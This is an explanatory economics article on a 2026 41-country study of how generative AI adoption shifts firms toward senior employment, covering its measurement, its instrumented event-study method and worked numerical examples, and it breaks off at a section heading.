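# Junior and senior employment after AI adoption in the 2026 study of 41 countries

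## What did the study ask, and what do "labor-saving" and "labor-augmenting" mean?

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text, code, images or other content on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have been trying to determine how generative AI affects labor demand, the number of workers firms want to employ at a given wage. Predictions have ranged from mass displacement of workers to almost no effect, and much of the early evidence came from a single country.

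In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, a working paper dated 21 September 2026, Bharat Chandar of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Bouke Klein Teeselink, a lecturer in economics at King's College London, study 41 countries to find out which workers firms want more of, and which they want fewer of, after adopting generative AI. They analyzed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records, and compared foreign affiliates of AI-adopting companies (units outside the company's home country) with similar control affiliates.

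The study found that the junior share of the workforce falls by 1.9 percentage points at AI adopters. Most of that fall comes from growth in senior employment, and little from a decline in junior employment. Total employment seems to grow modestly, though the study describes the evidence for this as only suggestive.

Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the authors' summary that, in exposed occupations, AI is "labor saving for junior workers and labor expanding for seniors". Nearly every term in that summary is similar to another with a different meaning, and confusing them misstates the result.

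### Who counts as exposed, and who counts as junior

Exposure measures how far generative AI could do an occupation's tasks, or speed them up, whether or not anyone uses AI for them. A translator whose employer bans AI is therefore as exposed as one who uses it all day. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of US payroll records, relies partly on exposure ratings, which estimate how susceptible each task in a standard catalogue of occupations is to automation by a language model.

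Adoption is a firm's actual use of the technology. Chandar and Klein Teeselink infer it from job advertisements that involve generative AI use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers and found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in use across occupations and tasks, "but far from all". In most of the occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of workers use it. An exposure score is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular employer has changed how it works.

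Good studies often need to measure both which firms adopt AI and which occupations are exposed to it. In Denmark, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) identified adopters from an official survey of firms' technology use, then used occupational exposure to see where hiring had changed inside those firms. The 41-country study also uses adoption to separate companies and exposure to separate the occupations within them, which is why its summary includes the qualifier "in exposed occupations." Senior employment shifts toward those occupations after adoption. For juniors, the study reports only that its point estimates suggest a shift away from them, so the evidence for the senior shift is stronger.

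"Junior" and "senior" refer here to the level of a job, not the worker's age, so a 45-year-old who retrains and takes a trainee post is a junior employee. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues groups people by age instead, and its best-known figure, a 19% employment shortfall in exposed occupations, concerns Americans aged 22 to 25. The two groupings overlap because most people start in junior jobs when they are young, but a worker leaves the 22–25 group on turning 26 and stays in the junior group until promoted.

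### Employment is not hiring

Employment is a stock, the number of people on the payroll at a given moment. Hiring is a flow into that stock, and departures are the flow out:

employment next quarter = employment this quarter + hires − departures

When juniors and seniors are counted separately, promotions also affect the numbers, because each one moves a person from the junior group to the senior group.

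A large change in hiring can leave total employment almost unchanged for some time. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms and their adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After one year, adoption had cut quarterly technical hiring by 29%, with no effect on departures or on overall technical headcount. For example, a hypothetical firm with 1,000 technical staff that normally hires 40 a quarter would make about 12 fewer hires after a 29% cut. That is 1.2% of its headcount, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If the cut persists, the shortfall accumulates, so a study of hiring can detect a change well before a study of employment does.

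The difference also affects who loses out, since reduced hiring hurts applicants while layoffs hurt people who already had jobs. An employment figure alone doesn't show which of these caused a decline.

Publicity for the 41-country study has blurred the difference between employment and recruitment. The summary line of King's College London's *AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally* (2026) attributes the increase to people "being recruited to senior roles at the expense of juniors". The paper's abstract reports growth in senior *employment*, which can also come from promotions or from fewer seniors leaving. The phrase "at the expense of" also suggests that seniors replaced juniors one for one, which is hard to reconcile with a result driven mainly by senior growth.

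### How the junior share can fall with no junior losing a job

The junior share is the number of junior employees divided by juniors and seniors together. Since it is a ratio, quite different events can produce the same movement in it. Consider an invented firm with 30 juniors and 70 seniors, and four things that might happen after it adopts AI:

| What the firm does | Juniors | Seniors | Junior share |
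|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 70 | 30.0% |
| Hires seven seniors | 30 | 77 | 28.0% |
| Promotes two juniors and leaves their old posts empty | 28 | 72 | 28.0% |
| Lays off three juniors | 27 | 70 | 27.8% |
| Hires three juniors and fifteen seniors | 33 | 85 | 28.0% |

In all four cases the junior share drops by about two percentage points, close to what the study found. A junior loses a job in only one of them, and in the last the firm employs more juniors than before. The drop in share alone doesn't show which of these happened, so the separate estimates for junior and senior employment matter more.

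The study compares adopters' affiliates with control affiliates, so a decline in junior employment means that adopters have fewer juniors than they would have had without adopting AI, not necessarily fewer than when they started. Suppose junior employment grows by 5% at the controls and by 2% at the adopters. The adopters then have about 3% fewer juniors than they would have had, and the estimated effect of adoption is negative, although they employ more juniors than before. Business Standard reported that senior employment at adopting companies rose 6.7% "over five years" while junior employment declined 3%, which reads like a description of changes in headcount over time.

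### Saving, expanding and augmenting

A technology is labor-saving for a type of worker if it lowers the number of those workers a firm wants to employ, and labor-augmenting if it raises that number. Both terms describe an outcome, and a technology can be one for juniors and the other for seniors at the same firm.

Labor-augmenting is a different sort of term. In everyday speech it means that a tool helps people do more. Growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output rises over the long run, gives it a formal meaning. Write a firm's output as

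Y = F(K, A × L)

where K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is the number of workers and A is how much effective labor each worker supplies. Technical change is labor-augmenting when it raises A. If A doubles, 50 people supply as much effective labor as 100 did before. Nothing in this definition settles whether the firm will then keep 50 people, 100 or 150.

The firm's choice depends heavily on its customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that higher productivity in an occupation can reduce or increase employment in it, depending among other things on the elasticity of demand for what its workers produce. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Economists call demand elastic if that number is above one and inelastic if it is below one.

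Suppose two firms, each with 100 workers, buy an AI tool that lets every worker produce 25% more. Wages don't change, so labor cost per unit falls by 20%. Both firms pass the whole saving on to their customers, so prices also fall by 20%.

The first firm builds small custom apps for shops and restaurants. Many owners want one but find it too expensive, so demand is elastic, with an elasticity of, say, 2. At the lower price, sales rise by 56%. Each worker now produces 25% more, so the firm needs 1.56 ÷ 1.25 = 1.25 times its old workforce, or 125 people.

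The second firm prepares the annual accounts that companies must file by law. A client needs only one set a year, however cheap it is, so demand is inelastic, with an elasticity of perhaps 0.5. Sales rise by only 12%, so the firm needs 1.12 ÷ 1.25 = 0.89 times its old workforce, or about 89 people.

Under these assumptions, headcount changes in proportion to A^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity. When productivity rises, headcount rises if ε is above one, falls if ε is below one, and stays the same if ε equals one. The same tool is labor-augmenting in both firms, but it is labor-expanding for the app builder and labor-saving for the accountants.

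These results depend on whether the firm cuts its price and whether its rivals also adopt AI. If the firm keeps the saving as profit instead of cutting its price, sales do not grow and headcount falls at both companies. An accounting firm that is alone in cutting its price can take clients from its rivals, so the demand it faces is much more elastic than demand for accounts as a whole, and it may well expand while the profession shrinks. Growth at adopting firms therefore does not imply growth in total employment. Likewise, firms replacing labor with AI need not mean that total employment falls. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), which finds firms substituting AI for paid labor, cautions that these are "micro-level substitution patterns not aggregate labor market outcomes".

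Even economists can use these terms loosely. The same passage describes a possible world in which "AI is labor-augmenting, and aggregate labor demand increases", as though the two naturally went together. They may, but the example of the accountants shows that AI can augment labor without increasing demand for it.

A third usage comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset on what people ask the AI model Claude to do. Its compilers label a request "automative" if it substitutes for a person's labor and "augmentative" if it complements that labor. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used those labels in earlier versions of their payroll study. In the August 2026 version, they kept "automation" but replaced "augmentation" with "complementary usage". They explained in a footnote that labor-augmenting technical change already has a formal meaning in the growth literature, while "complementarity"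 directly names the relationship they were examining. They kept the Index's labels only when referring to its classifications in tables and figures.

Chandar, an author of both papers, and Klein Teeselink use "labor expanding" for the effect on seniors. The term describes how many seniors firms want and leaves open how AI changes each senior's work. The elasticity argument alone cannot explain why demand for juniors and seniors would diverge. Both groups in a firm usually work on the same products for the same customers, so cheaper production and higher sales push demand for both in the same direction. For demand to diverge, AI has to change the tasks specific to each group.

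## How did the study measure AI adoption and isolate its effect?

To measure how AI changes a firm's staffing, researchers need to know when the firm started using AI and how many junior and senior employees it had before and after. Researchers can get both from data, but they can't observe how those numbers would have changed without AI. They have to estimate that by comparing the firm with others, and most of the difficulty is in choosing which ones.

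### The data

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* uses job postings to identify which companies were using generative AI, and employment records to identify who worked for them. The study covers January 2021 to March 2026, according to Business Standard. The first 23 of those 63 months, ending with the month of ChatGPT's release, are needed to show how workforces were changing before generative AI could have affected them.

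The main estimate covers only foreign affiliates, so its precision depends more on their number than on the size of the whole dataset.

The summary of the 41-country study omits the supplier of its employment records. Research that spans many countries often relies on commercial databases. Raymond and Dillon, for example, took headcounts, hires and departures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. They included only firms headquartered in the Americas and Europe, partly because Revelio's coverage is comprehensive there. If the 41-country study used a similar database, coverage may be thinner in some countries than in others.

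Another weakness of online professional profiles, a common source for such databases, is that people update them when they like. If people post a promotion the same day but leave a lost trainee job up for six months, the data will show senior growth immediately and junior decline six months late.

### Reading AI adoption from job advertisements

Chandar and Klein Teeselink infer AI adoption from the text of job advertisements. A company that has started using generative AI often mentions it when recruiting. For example, it may advertise for an engineer to connect a language model to its customer database, or for a marketing assistant who can draft copy with ChatGPT. Because the advertisements are dated, they can indicate roughly when a company adopted AI as well as whether it did.

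Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) identify adopters in US data more narrowly, by searching job postings for "GenAI integrators", who would implement the technology inside the firm. A company that hires an integrator has almost certainly committed money to AI, whereas one that lists ChatGPT as a desirable skill for a marketing job may only have copied the phrase from a competitor. The stricter definition counts fewer false adopters but misses more real ones.

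Advertisements are useful because they exist in every country and every month. The Danish survey that Bonin and colleagues used has asked about AI only since 2022, so they could date adoption only for firms that first used AI in 2023 or later. Raymond and Dillon had GitHub's records of which firms had adopted Copilot. Those records are more reliable than an inference from advertisements, but they cover only one product.

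However, a firm can use AI without mentioning it in a job advertisement. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. Many firms can buy licenses for their existing staff, so they don't need to advertise a job. Raymond and Dillon found that companies that adopted Copilot generally provided it to most of their technical workforce.

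Employees also bring in AI themselves. Nordqvist (2026), in *German staff are bringing AI into work before employers formalise its use*, reports a University of Konstanz survey of 1,105 employed people, 38% of whom used AI at work. Only 55% of those users said their employer had officially introduced the tool they used most. An employer that doesn't know about a tool is unlikely to mention it in a job advertisement.

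Missing these firms has little effect on the estimate if they use AI lightly. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Firms that have changed how they work without advertising it distort the estimate more. Suppose adoption lowers the junior share by 2 percentage points, and a quarter of the supposed non-adopters use AI as intensively as the adopters. The junior share of the comparison group then falls by half a point, and a simple comparison gives an effect of 1.5 points instead of 2.

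A more serious risk is that using job advertisements to identify AI adopters selects firms that were already recruiting senior staff. Revelio Labs' *Is AI responsible for the rise in entry level unemployment* reports that the share of postings that mention AI tools has been at least five percentage points higher for non-entry-level roles than for entry-level ones, and that the gap has been growing.

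Using job advertisements to identify AI adopters could mislead. Suppose two firms use AI to the same extent, and each mentions it in 2% of advertisements for junior posts and 7% of those for senior posts. One firm posts 80 junior advertisements and 20 senior ones, and on average three of the 100 mention AI. The other posts 20 junior and 80 senior, and on average six mention AI. If a firm counts as an adopter once it has posted five advertisements that mention AI, the second firm will usually qualify and the first usually won't. The second firm's senior workforce will also grow faster because it is hiring more seniors. A researcher would then find that "adopters" expand their senior staff, even though AI had no effect on either firm. This problem is important for the 41-country study because senior growth accounts for most of the fall in the junior share.

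AI adoption is also easier to detect at large firms because they post more advertisements in which they could mention AI. Large firms do adopt AI more often. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports UK adoption rates that rise from 24.3% at firms with fewer than ten employees to 44.4% at firms with 250 or more. But a raw count of advertisements that mention AI would exaggerate this difference, so a careful measure has to account for how much each firm advertises.

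Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI can also lead employers to post more vacancies with less intention of filling them. This would be a serious problem if the study used postings to measure hiring, but it matters less because the junior and senior numbers come from employment records.

### Sorting jobs by seniority and exposure

A typical employment record contains an employer, a job title and dates, so someone has to classify titles such as "associate" or "analyst II" as junior or senior. The 41-country study's summary does not include its rule for doing this. Revelio codes seniority for each role, and Raymond and Dillon distinguish junior from experienced workers in Revelio's data. Chandar and Klein Teeselink may likewise have relied on a supplier's codes.

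The definition of "junior" can affect the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated an analysis of remote work and junior hiring, but identified junior workers by age instead of Revelio's seniority codes. The original analysis had found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened greatly after accounting for remote work, while in their version the link persisted. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the different datasets, but list the definition as another possible cause.

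Job titles also vary from country to country. Because the study compares changes, it doesn't matter if Brazilian firms call more jobs "senior" than British firms do, as long as that difference stays constant. But a change in titles at the time of adoption could distort the results. For example, a firm with 30 juniors and 70 seniors that renames two of its junior analysts "AI workflow leads" could cut its measured junior share from 30% to 28% without hiring, losing or properly promoting anyone.

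Measuring exposure also requires matching each job title to an occupation and each occupation to a score. The summary does not specify which score the study used. If the score uses task ratings like those in the payroll study, it relies on O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations. In a simplified version, an occupation with ten equally important tasks, six of which a language model could do or speed up, would score 0.6. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assign scores to workers by occupation code and sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Job titles were missing for roughly 30% of their sample, so where possible they used the code from another of the same worker's records.

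American task lists fit other countries imperfectly. For example, a bookkeeper whose clients keep paper receipts has fewer tasks that AI can take over than one whose clients have moved everything online. Such mismatches cannot produce the study's main result, because the junior share covers the whole workforce, regardless of exposure to AI. They can only distort the finding about which occupations juniors and seniors moved into or out of.

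Researchers can also compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, without using adoption data. Klein Teeselink did this in earlier work with Daniel Carey, using hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI automation.

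With that approach, any other shock that hits the same occupations at the same time can look like an effect of AI. Raymond and Dillon found that monthly hiring fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024 at firms that never adopted Copilot during their study. They estimate that contractions specific to these occupations account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same line of work removes the effect of such shocks, provided they hit both groups equally.

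### Why adopters and non-adopters are hard to compare

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't a promising direction, but, citing Chandar and Klein Teeselink, they list four difficulties: firms choose whether to adopt AI, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms act in anticipation of it, and its effects spread to other firms. All four apply to Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison of US adopters with non-adopters.

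Firms that choose AI differ from other firms. In Raymond and Dillon's data, early adopters were hiring more workers each month even before Copilot was on sale. They were also larger, with a higher share of technical staff and a lower share of juniors. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at younger and more productive firms, and Coyle and colleagues found that adoption is more likely at firms that are good at setting targets. If a firm is already building up a team of experienced engineers when it buys an AI tool, anyone who simply compares adopters with non-adopters will attribute the whole expansion to the tool.

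Adopters can start with fewer juniors without biasing the comparison, as long as they and non-adopters would have followed parallel trends without AI. But remote work may have put adopters on a different trend. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, and other research suggesting that remote work harms young workers' prospects. A firm that went remote in 2021 might therefore have kept reducing its junior hiring through 2024 even without AI.

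Measurement errors include wrong adoption dates as well as missed adopters. If a firm tests a tool for six months before advertising for someone to run it, its staffing could start to change before its recorded adoption date.

Anticipation has a similar effect. A manager who expects an AI system in September may stop filling junior vacancies in March. If the junior share falls from 30% to 29% during the wait and to 28% once the system is running, a comparison that starts in September captures only one point of the two-point fall. The early decline also looks like the kind of existing trend that makes a comparison suspect, because it can be impossible to tell from the data alone whether a firm was preparing for AI or cutting juniors for some other reason.

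Spillovers, which economists call general equilibrium effects, change the non-adopting firms used for comparison. Juniors whom adopters turn away often look for work at firms without AI. For example, if the junior share fell by 1.5 points at adopters and rose by 0.4 points at non-adopters, which now had more applicants to choose from, the gap would be 1.9 points, more than the change at the adopters themselves. Similarly, when adopters take customers from non-adopters, the estimated effect of AI includes both the adopters' growth and the non-adopters' shrinkage.

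### The instrumented event study

An event study lines firms up by the date of an event, here the adoption of AI, and follows them before and after it. The effect on the junior share *k* quarters after adoption is

effect after *k* quarters = (change in junior share at adopters) − (change in junior share at controls)

where both changes run from the last quarter before adoption to quarter *k*. This removes permanent differences between the two groups, along with any shock that hits both alike. It doesn't remove the problem that adopters chose to adopt.

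To address that problem, the study uses an instrument, which is something that affects AI adoption but has no other influence on staffing. A lottery that gave firms free AI licenses would be ideal. Raymond and Dillon found something close to this in the timing of GitHub contract reviews. Large firms review their software contracts on a regular schedule, and buying Copilot during a review took less effort than starting a separate purchase. Firms had set these schedules before Copilot existed, so their review dates affected when they were likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

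Chandar and Klein Teeselink used multinational companies to isolate the effect of AI adoption. Their summary calls the method an "instrumented event study" but does not name the instrument. The most natural reading is that the parent company's adoption is the instrument for its affiliates' adoption, and the steps below are a reconstruction based on that reading.

In an invented example, a Dutch insurer's head office in Rotterdam decides to use generative AI, mostly for reasons to do with the business as a whole. Its IT department then provides the same tools to staff in the São Paulo office. The decision came from outside that office, so its managers didn't adopt AI because they were about to change their mix of staff.

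The researchers first use the Dutch parent company's job advertisements to date its adoption of AI. This would also weaken the link between advertising for seniors and counting as an adopter, because an advertisement for a senior engineer in Rotterdam adds nobody to the payroll in São Paulo. Some link would remain, since a company that wants more seniors in one country may want them everywhere.

Next they look for controls in the same country and industry, such as Brazilian offices of foreign insurers that have not adopted AI. A Brazilian recession or a change in Brazilian employment law would then affect both groups, so it is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of AI.

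Before estimating AI's effect, the researchers check earlier trends. If the junior share at the adopter's affiliates was already falling relative to the controls in the two years before Rotterdam adopted AI, something other than AI was probably responsible. If the gap between the two groups was steady and changed only after adoption, AI is a more credible explanation, though another change could have happened at the same time.

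The study period makes this check harder than usual. In the US, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that early in the pandemic, employment grew much faster in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones. That lead was largest around the middle of 2020 and had faded by November 2022. Data that start in January 2021 therefore begin partway through the decline and include no normal period before it. Employment in those years probably changed differently at an affiliate full of programmers than at one full of warehouse staff, so good controls also need a similar mix of occupations.

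The last step is to turn the comparison into an effect of AI adoption. Not every affiliate follows its parent, and some affiliates of non-adopting parents take up AI on their own, so the researchers have to allow for how much adoption the instrument actually causes. The figures here are invented:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates using AI: adopting parents | 5% | 40% | +35 points |
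| Affiliates using AI: control parents | 5% | 20% | +15 points |
| Junior share: adopting parents | 30.00% | 29.40% | −0.60 points |
| Junior share: control parents | 31.00% | 30.78% | −0.22 points |

The instrument raises adoption by 35 − 15 = 20 points. It changes the junior share by −0.60 + 0.22 = −0.38 points. The estimated effect of adoption is the second number divided by the first:

−0.38 ÷ 0.20 = −1.9 points

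Out of every 100 affiliates, 20 use AI because their parent adopted it, and the other 80 would have made the same choice about AI regardless. If the parent's decision changed staffing only at those 20, an average fall of 0.38 points across all 100 means an average fall of 1.9 points among the 20. Economists call this calculation, 0.38 divided by 0.20, a Wald ratio.

In Raymond and Dillon's data, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot a year after a contract review. Technical hiring at the reviewed firms slowed from roughly 55 hires a quarter to about 51 on average. For the firms that adopted because of the review, the ratio implies a drop to about 39.

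Dividing by 0.20 multiplies both the fall and its margin of error by five. If the fall of 0.38 points has a margin of error of 0.2 points either way, the estimate of 1.9 has a margin of about one point, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 0.20.

Missing some adopters usually makes an effect look too small, but in an instrumented comparison it can make the effect look too large. Suppose advertisements reveal only half of the affiliates that use AI, in both groups. The data show that the parent's decision raised adoption by 20 points, but the true increase would be 40 points. The correct effect would then be −0.38 ÷ 0.40 = −0.95 points, instead of −0.38 ÷ 0.20 = −1.9 points.

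### Could the parent change its affiliates in other ways?

The method depends on the assumption that a parent's adoption affects the staffing of its affiliates only through the affiliates' own use of AI. Economists call this the exclusion restriction, and no test can prove it. Small violations matter because dividing by 0.20 multiplies errors by five. If 0.10 of the 0.38 points came from something else the parent did, the correct estimate would be −0.28 ÷ 0.20 = −1.4 points.

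A parent company that adopts AI may well reorganize at the same time. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use its model Claude. They said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around it. These companies are Anthropic's customers and probably more committed to AI than most, but large multinationals that advertise for AI skills may resemble them.

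Reorganization can bias the estimate when it does not result from an office's own use of AI. If Rotterdam merges departments worldwide and the São Paulo office loses its trainee program without ever using the new tools, the method wrongly attributes that loss to AI use in São Paulo. But if the São Paulo office rearranges its teams because its staff now use AI, the change is part of AI's effect and belongs in the result.

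When work moves between countries, the ratio overstates how much adoption affects each affiliate that adopts AI. For example, if AI in Rotterdam takes over claims for the Dutch market that juniors in São Paulo used to process, the junior share in São Paulo falls although nobody there uses AI. AI did cause that fall, but the ratio assigns the entire change to the affiliates that adopted AI.

Raymond and Dillon looked for movements of this kind between firms' home countries and India, their main offshore engineering hub. They found no evidence that Copilot adoption shifted hiring toward India, and their point estimates suggest that hiring slowed somewhat more there than at headquarters. This counts against the idea that adopters were sending coding jobs to cheaper countries. It is weaker evidence against work moving the other way, because hiring would also slow more in India if AI at headquarters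 were replacing work that offshore teams used to do.

Business Standard reports that the 41-country study found a shift away from juniors in numerous countries, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UK. If companies had merely moved junior work from one affiliate to another, some countries should have gained juniors as others lost them. However, a company that moved junior work back to head office, or into one or two hubs, could still reduce the junior share at most of its affiliates.

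Ordinary cost-cutting would also not obviously shift senior employment toward AI-exposed occupations, so the shift the study found is some evidence that AI was involved. The shift is weaker evidence against relocation, because people can often do AI-exposed jobs remotely, and remote work can often move abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only two occupations suited to remote work among the least exposed fifth.

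Placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, would help more. Raymond and Dillon found that contract reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch, or on the hiring of non-technical professionals such as accountants after it. If the reviews had prompted general budget cuts, hiring should have fallen in both cases. Similar tests for the affiliates would check whether a parent's adoption in 2024 is correlated with a change in the affiliates' junior share in 2021, and whether adoption is followed by changes among staff whose work AI barely affects.

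Even with a perfect exclusion restriction, the parent companies still chose whether to adopt AI for their foreign affiliates, and companies that choose AI differ from those that don't. A parent that sets demanding targets and prefers experienced staff probably manages its foreign affiliates that way too. If the parent's decision is indeed the instrument, it is less random than the timing of Raymond and Dillon's contract reviews, which nobody chose with AI in mind. The 41-country estimate therefore depends heavily on how well the control affiliates match and how steady the earlier trends were. An instrument of this kind also does little about spillovers, since juniors whom an adopter's affiliate turns away may apply to a control affiliate nearby.

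### Which firms does the estimate describe?

On this reading, the 1.9-point figure is an average for affiliates that use AI because their parent adopted it. It excludes, for example, an engineering center in Bangalore that would have bought AI tools anyway and a sales office that would ignore them whatever head office said. The effect could be larger at the engineering center, which wanted AI for its own purposes, or smaller at an office that received AI without asking for it.

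Affiliates also differ from their head offices. Many exist to sell, provide support or do a particular kind of work for the rest of the group, while the parent keeps strategy and much of its research at home. A result for affiliates applies to headquarters only if AI changes both kinds of work in similar ways.

The results are even harder to extend to domestic firms. Multinationals tend to be large, with legal and IT departments that can introduce a tool in many countries at once. A family business with 20 employees has no parent company to follow. Firm size also seems to matter for the effects of AI. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found that the employment shortfall at adopters came entirely from those with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, a response that a study of multinationals could easily miss.

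New firms are also missing from the study, since start-ups rarely have foreign affiliates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI are leaner, more technical and more senior than others. If such firms gain market share, the junior share of employment across the economy could fall further than a study of established companies suggests.

The technology also changed during the study. Raymond and Dillon point out that any single study of AI captures a particular generation of products. Theirs covered Copilot between 2023 and mid-2025, when it suggested code and answered questions in a chat window. The enterprise version of Claude Code, a newer coding tool, appeared in August 2025. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's data end in March 2026, so they can follow a company that adopted AI in early 2023 for about three years, but one that started with Claude Code for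 only seven months. Their evidence on longer-run effects therefore comes from firms that began with the earlier tools.

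## How much did junior and senior employment change?

The Bloomberg story in Business Standard gives the size of each change at AI adopters. The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* describes the changes in words, and its wording gives some idea of how confident Chandar and Klein Teeselink are in each result.

| Outcome at AI adopters | Estimate | Description in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
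| Junior share | −1.9 percentage points | Falls relative to control affiliates |
| Senior employment | +6.7% | Grows, and is the main reason the share falls |
| Junior employment | −3% | Not the main reason the share falls |
| Total employment | Modest growth | "Suggestive evidence" |

Neither text includes margins of error, so readers can't tell from them whether the range around the 6.7% figure is narrow, such as 5% to 8%, or wide, such as 1% to 12%.

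### Growth over time, or a gap between two groups?

The senior and junior figures are almost certainly differences between adopters' affiliates and control affiliates, because an event study with a control group estimates such differences. Bloomberg's phrase "over five years" roughly matches the length of the dataset, but even a company that adopted ChatGPT on its release had used it for only about 40 months when the data ended. Bloomberg's story also opens with a comparison, reporting that companies using AI are adding more jobs than those that aren't.

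Raw growth would be a poor measure of AI's effect, because early adopters, like those in Raymond and Dillon's data, were often expanding already. But a gap doesn't reveal what happened to actual headcounts. Here are two invented cases in which the estimated effects are exactly +6.7% for seniors and −3% for juniors:

| | Controls, seniors and juniors alike | Adopters' seniors | Adopters' juniors |
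|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | +8% | +15.2% | +4.8% |
| Slump | −4% | +2.4% | −6.9% |

Adopters employ more juniors than before during the boom, but in the slump their junior employment falls by more than twice the 3% figure.

It is also unclear from the abstract and the Bloomberg story whether the reported figures are averages over the period after adoption or values at one point in it. An event study produces a separate estimate for each quarter after adoption, so researchers can report either. If the effect on senior employment grew evenly from zero to 12% over three years, the average would be about 6%, half the effect at the end. If the effect instead reached 6% within a few months and stayed there, the average would be nearly the same, but firms would have finished adjusting in those first months. Without knowing which kind of figure was reported, it would be unsafe to turn 6.7% into an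 annual rate or project it forward.

### What the percentages mean for 1,000 employees

This example uses an affiliate that would have 1,000 employees without AI, 29% of them junior. The 29% is an assumption, chosen because it makes the published figures consistent with each other.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 290 | 281 | −9 (−3.0%) |
| Seniors | 710 | 758 | +48 (+6.7%) |
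| Total | 1,000 | 1,039 | +39 (+3.9%) |
| Junior share | 29.0% | 27.1% | −1.9 points |

The affiliate gains more than five seniors for every junior it loses. Its total employment grows by 3.9%, which is the average of the two changes, weighted by the size of each group:

0.29 × (−3%) + 0.71 × 6.7% = 3.9%

This 3.9% follows from the assumed 29% and is not an estimate from the study, though it is compatible with "modest" growth.

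The 48 additional seniors could be new recruits, promoted juniors or people who would otherwise have left. The affiliate could promote nine juniors, leave their old posts empty and gain the other 39 seniors by hiring more or losing fewer. It could also promote 48 juniors and hire 39 new ones to replace most of them. All the senior growth would then come from promotions, and the affiliate would hire more juniors than it would have without AI. Both routes match the table, which implies that 39 more people work there through additional hiring, fewer departures or both.

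Losing nine of 290 junior posts is a cut of about 3%, but it would remove 13% of one year's openings if the affiliate normally hires 70 juniors a year to replace those who leave or are promoted. Hiring would recover once the affiliate reached its new, smaller number of juniors, unless the effect kept growing.

### How much of the fall comes from each group?

If only senior employment had changed, the junior share would have fallen from 29.0% to 27.7%, or 1.3 points. If only junior employment had changed, the share would have fallen to 28.4%, or 0.6 points. Senior growth therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the fall.

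That proportion hardly depends on the assumed 29%. For small changes,

change in junior share ≈ *s* × (1 − *s*) × (junior growth − senior growth)

where *s* is the starting junior share. With the figures above, this gives 0.29 × 0.71 × (−3 − 6.7), or about −2.0 points, close to the exact answer of −1.9. The formula multiplies both growth rates by the same factor, so their relative contributions depend only on their sizes. Of the 9.7-point gap between them, 6.7 points come from seniors, whether the affiliate starts with 10% juniors or 50%.

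Juniors account for a third of the fall, which is more than many readers would expect from the abstract's phrase "rather than from a fall in junior employment." Chandar and Klein Teeselink may have worded it this way because they don't consider the 3% decline precise enough to rely on.

The size of the fall depends much more on the starting share. The same two percentage changes lower the junior share by 0.8 points at an affiliate that starts with 10% juniors and by 2.4 points at one that starts with 50%. Working backward from the published fall of 1.9 points gives a starting share of about 25% to 33%, allowing for rounding. A starting share of about 73% would also produce a 1.9-point fall, but total employment would then shrink slightly, contrary to the study's suggestive evidence of growth.

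Even so, 29% may not be the true average at these affiliates. Researchers usually estimate the effects on juniors, on seniors and on the junior share separately, so the results may not be exactly consistent. For example, two affiliates with junior shares of 10% and 50% have an average share of 30%. If each has 6.7% more seniors and 3% fewer juniors, their junior shares fall by 0.8 and 2.4 percentage points, an average of 1.6. The same changes at a single affiliate with a 30% junior share would lower that share by 2.0 points.

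Affiliates without juniors cause another mismatch. Economists often measure employment growth in logarithms, and zero has no logarithm. An affiliate staffed entirely by seniors would therefore drop out of such a calculation for junior employment, but its junior share is 0%, so it could remain in the calculation for the share.

The average change across affiliates can also differ from the change in the total number of workers. If senior employment rose by 7% at nine affiliates with 100 seniors each and by 2% at one with 5,000, the average increase per affiliate would be 6.5%, but the total number of seniors would rise by only 2.8%. Whether the 6.7% figure reflects the average affiliate or total senior employment depends on whether the researchers gave larger affiliates more weight.

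### Why 1.9 points is not 1.9%

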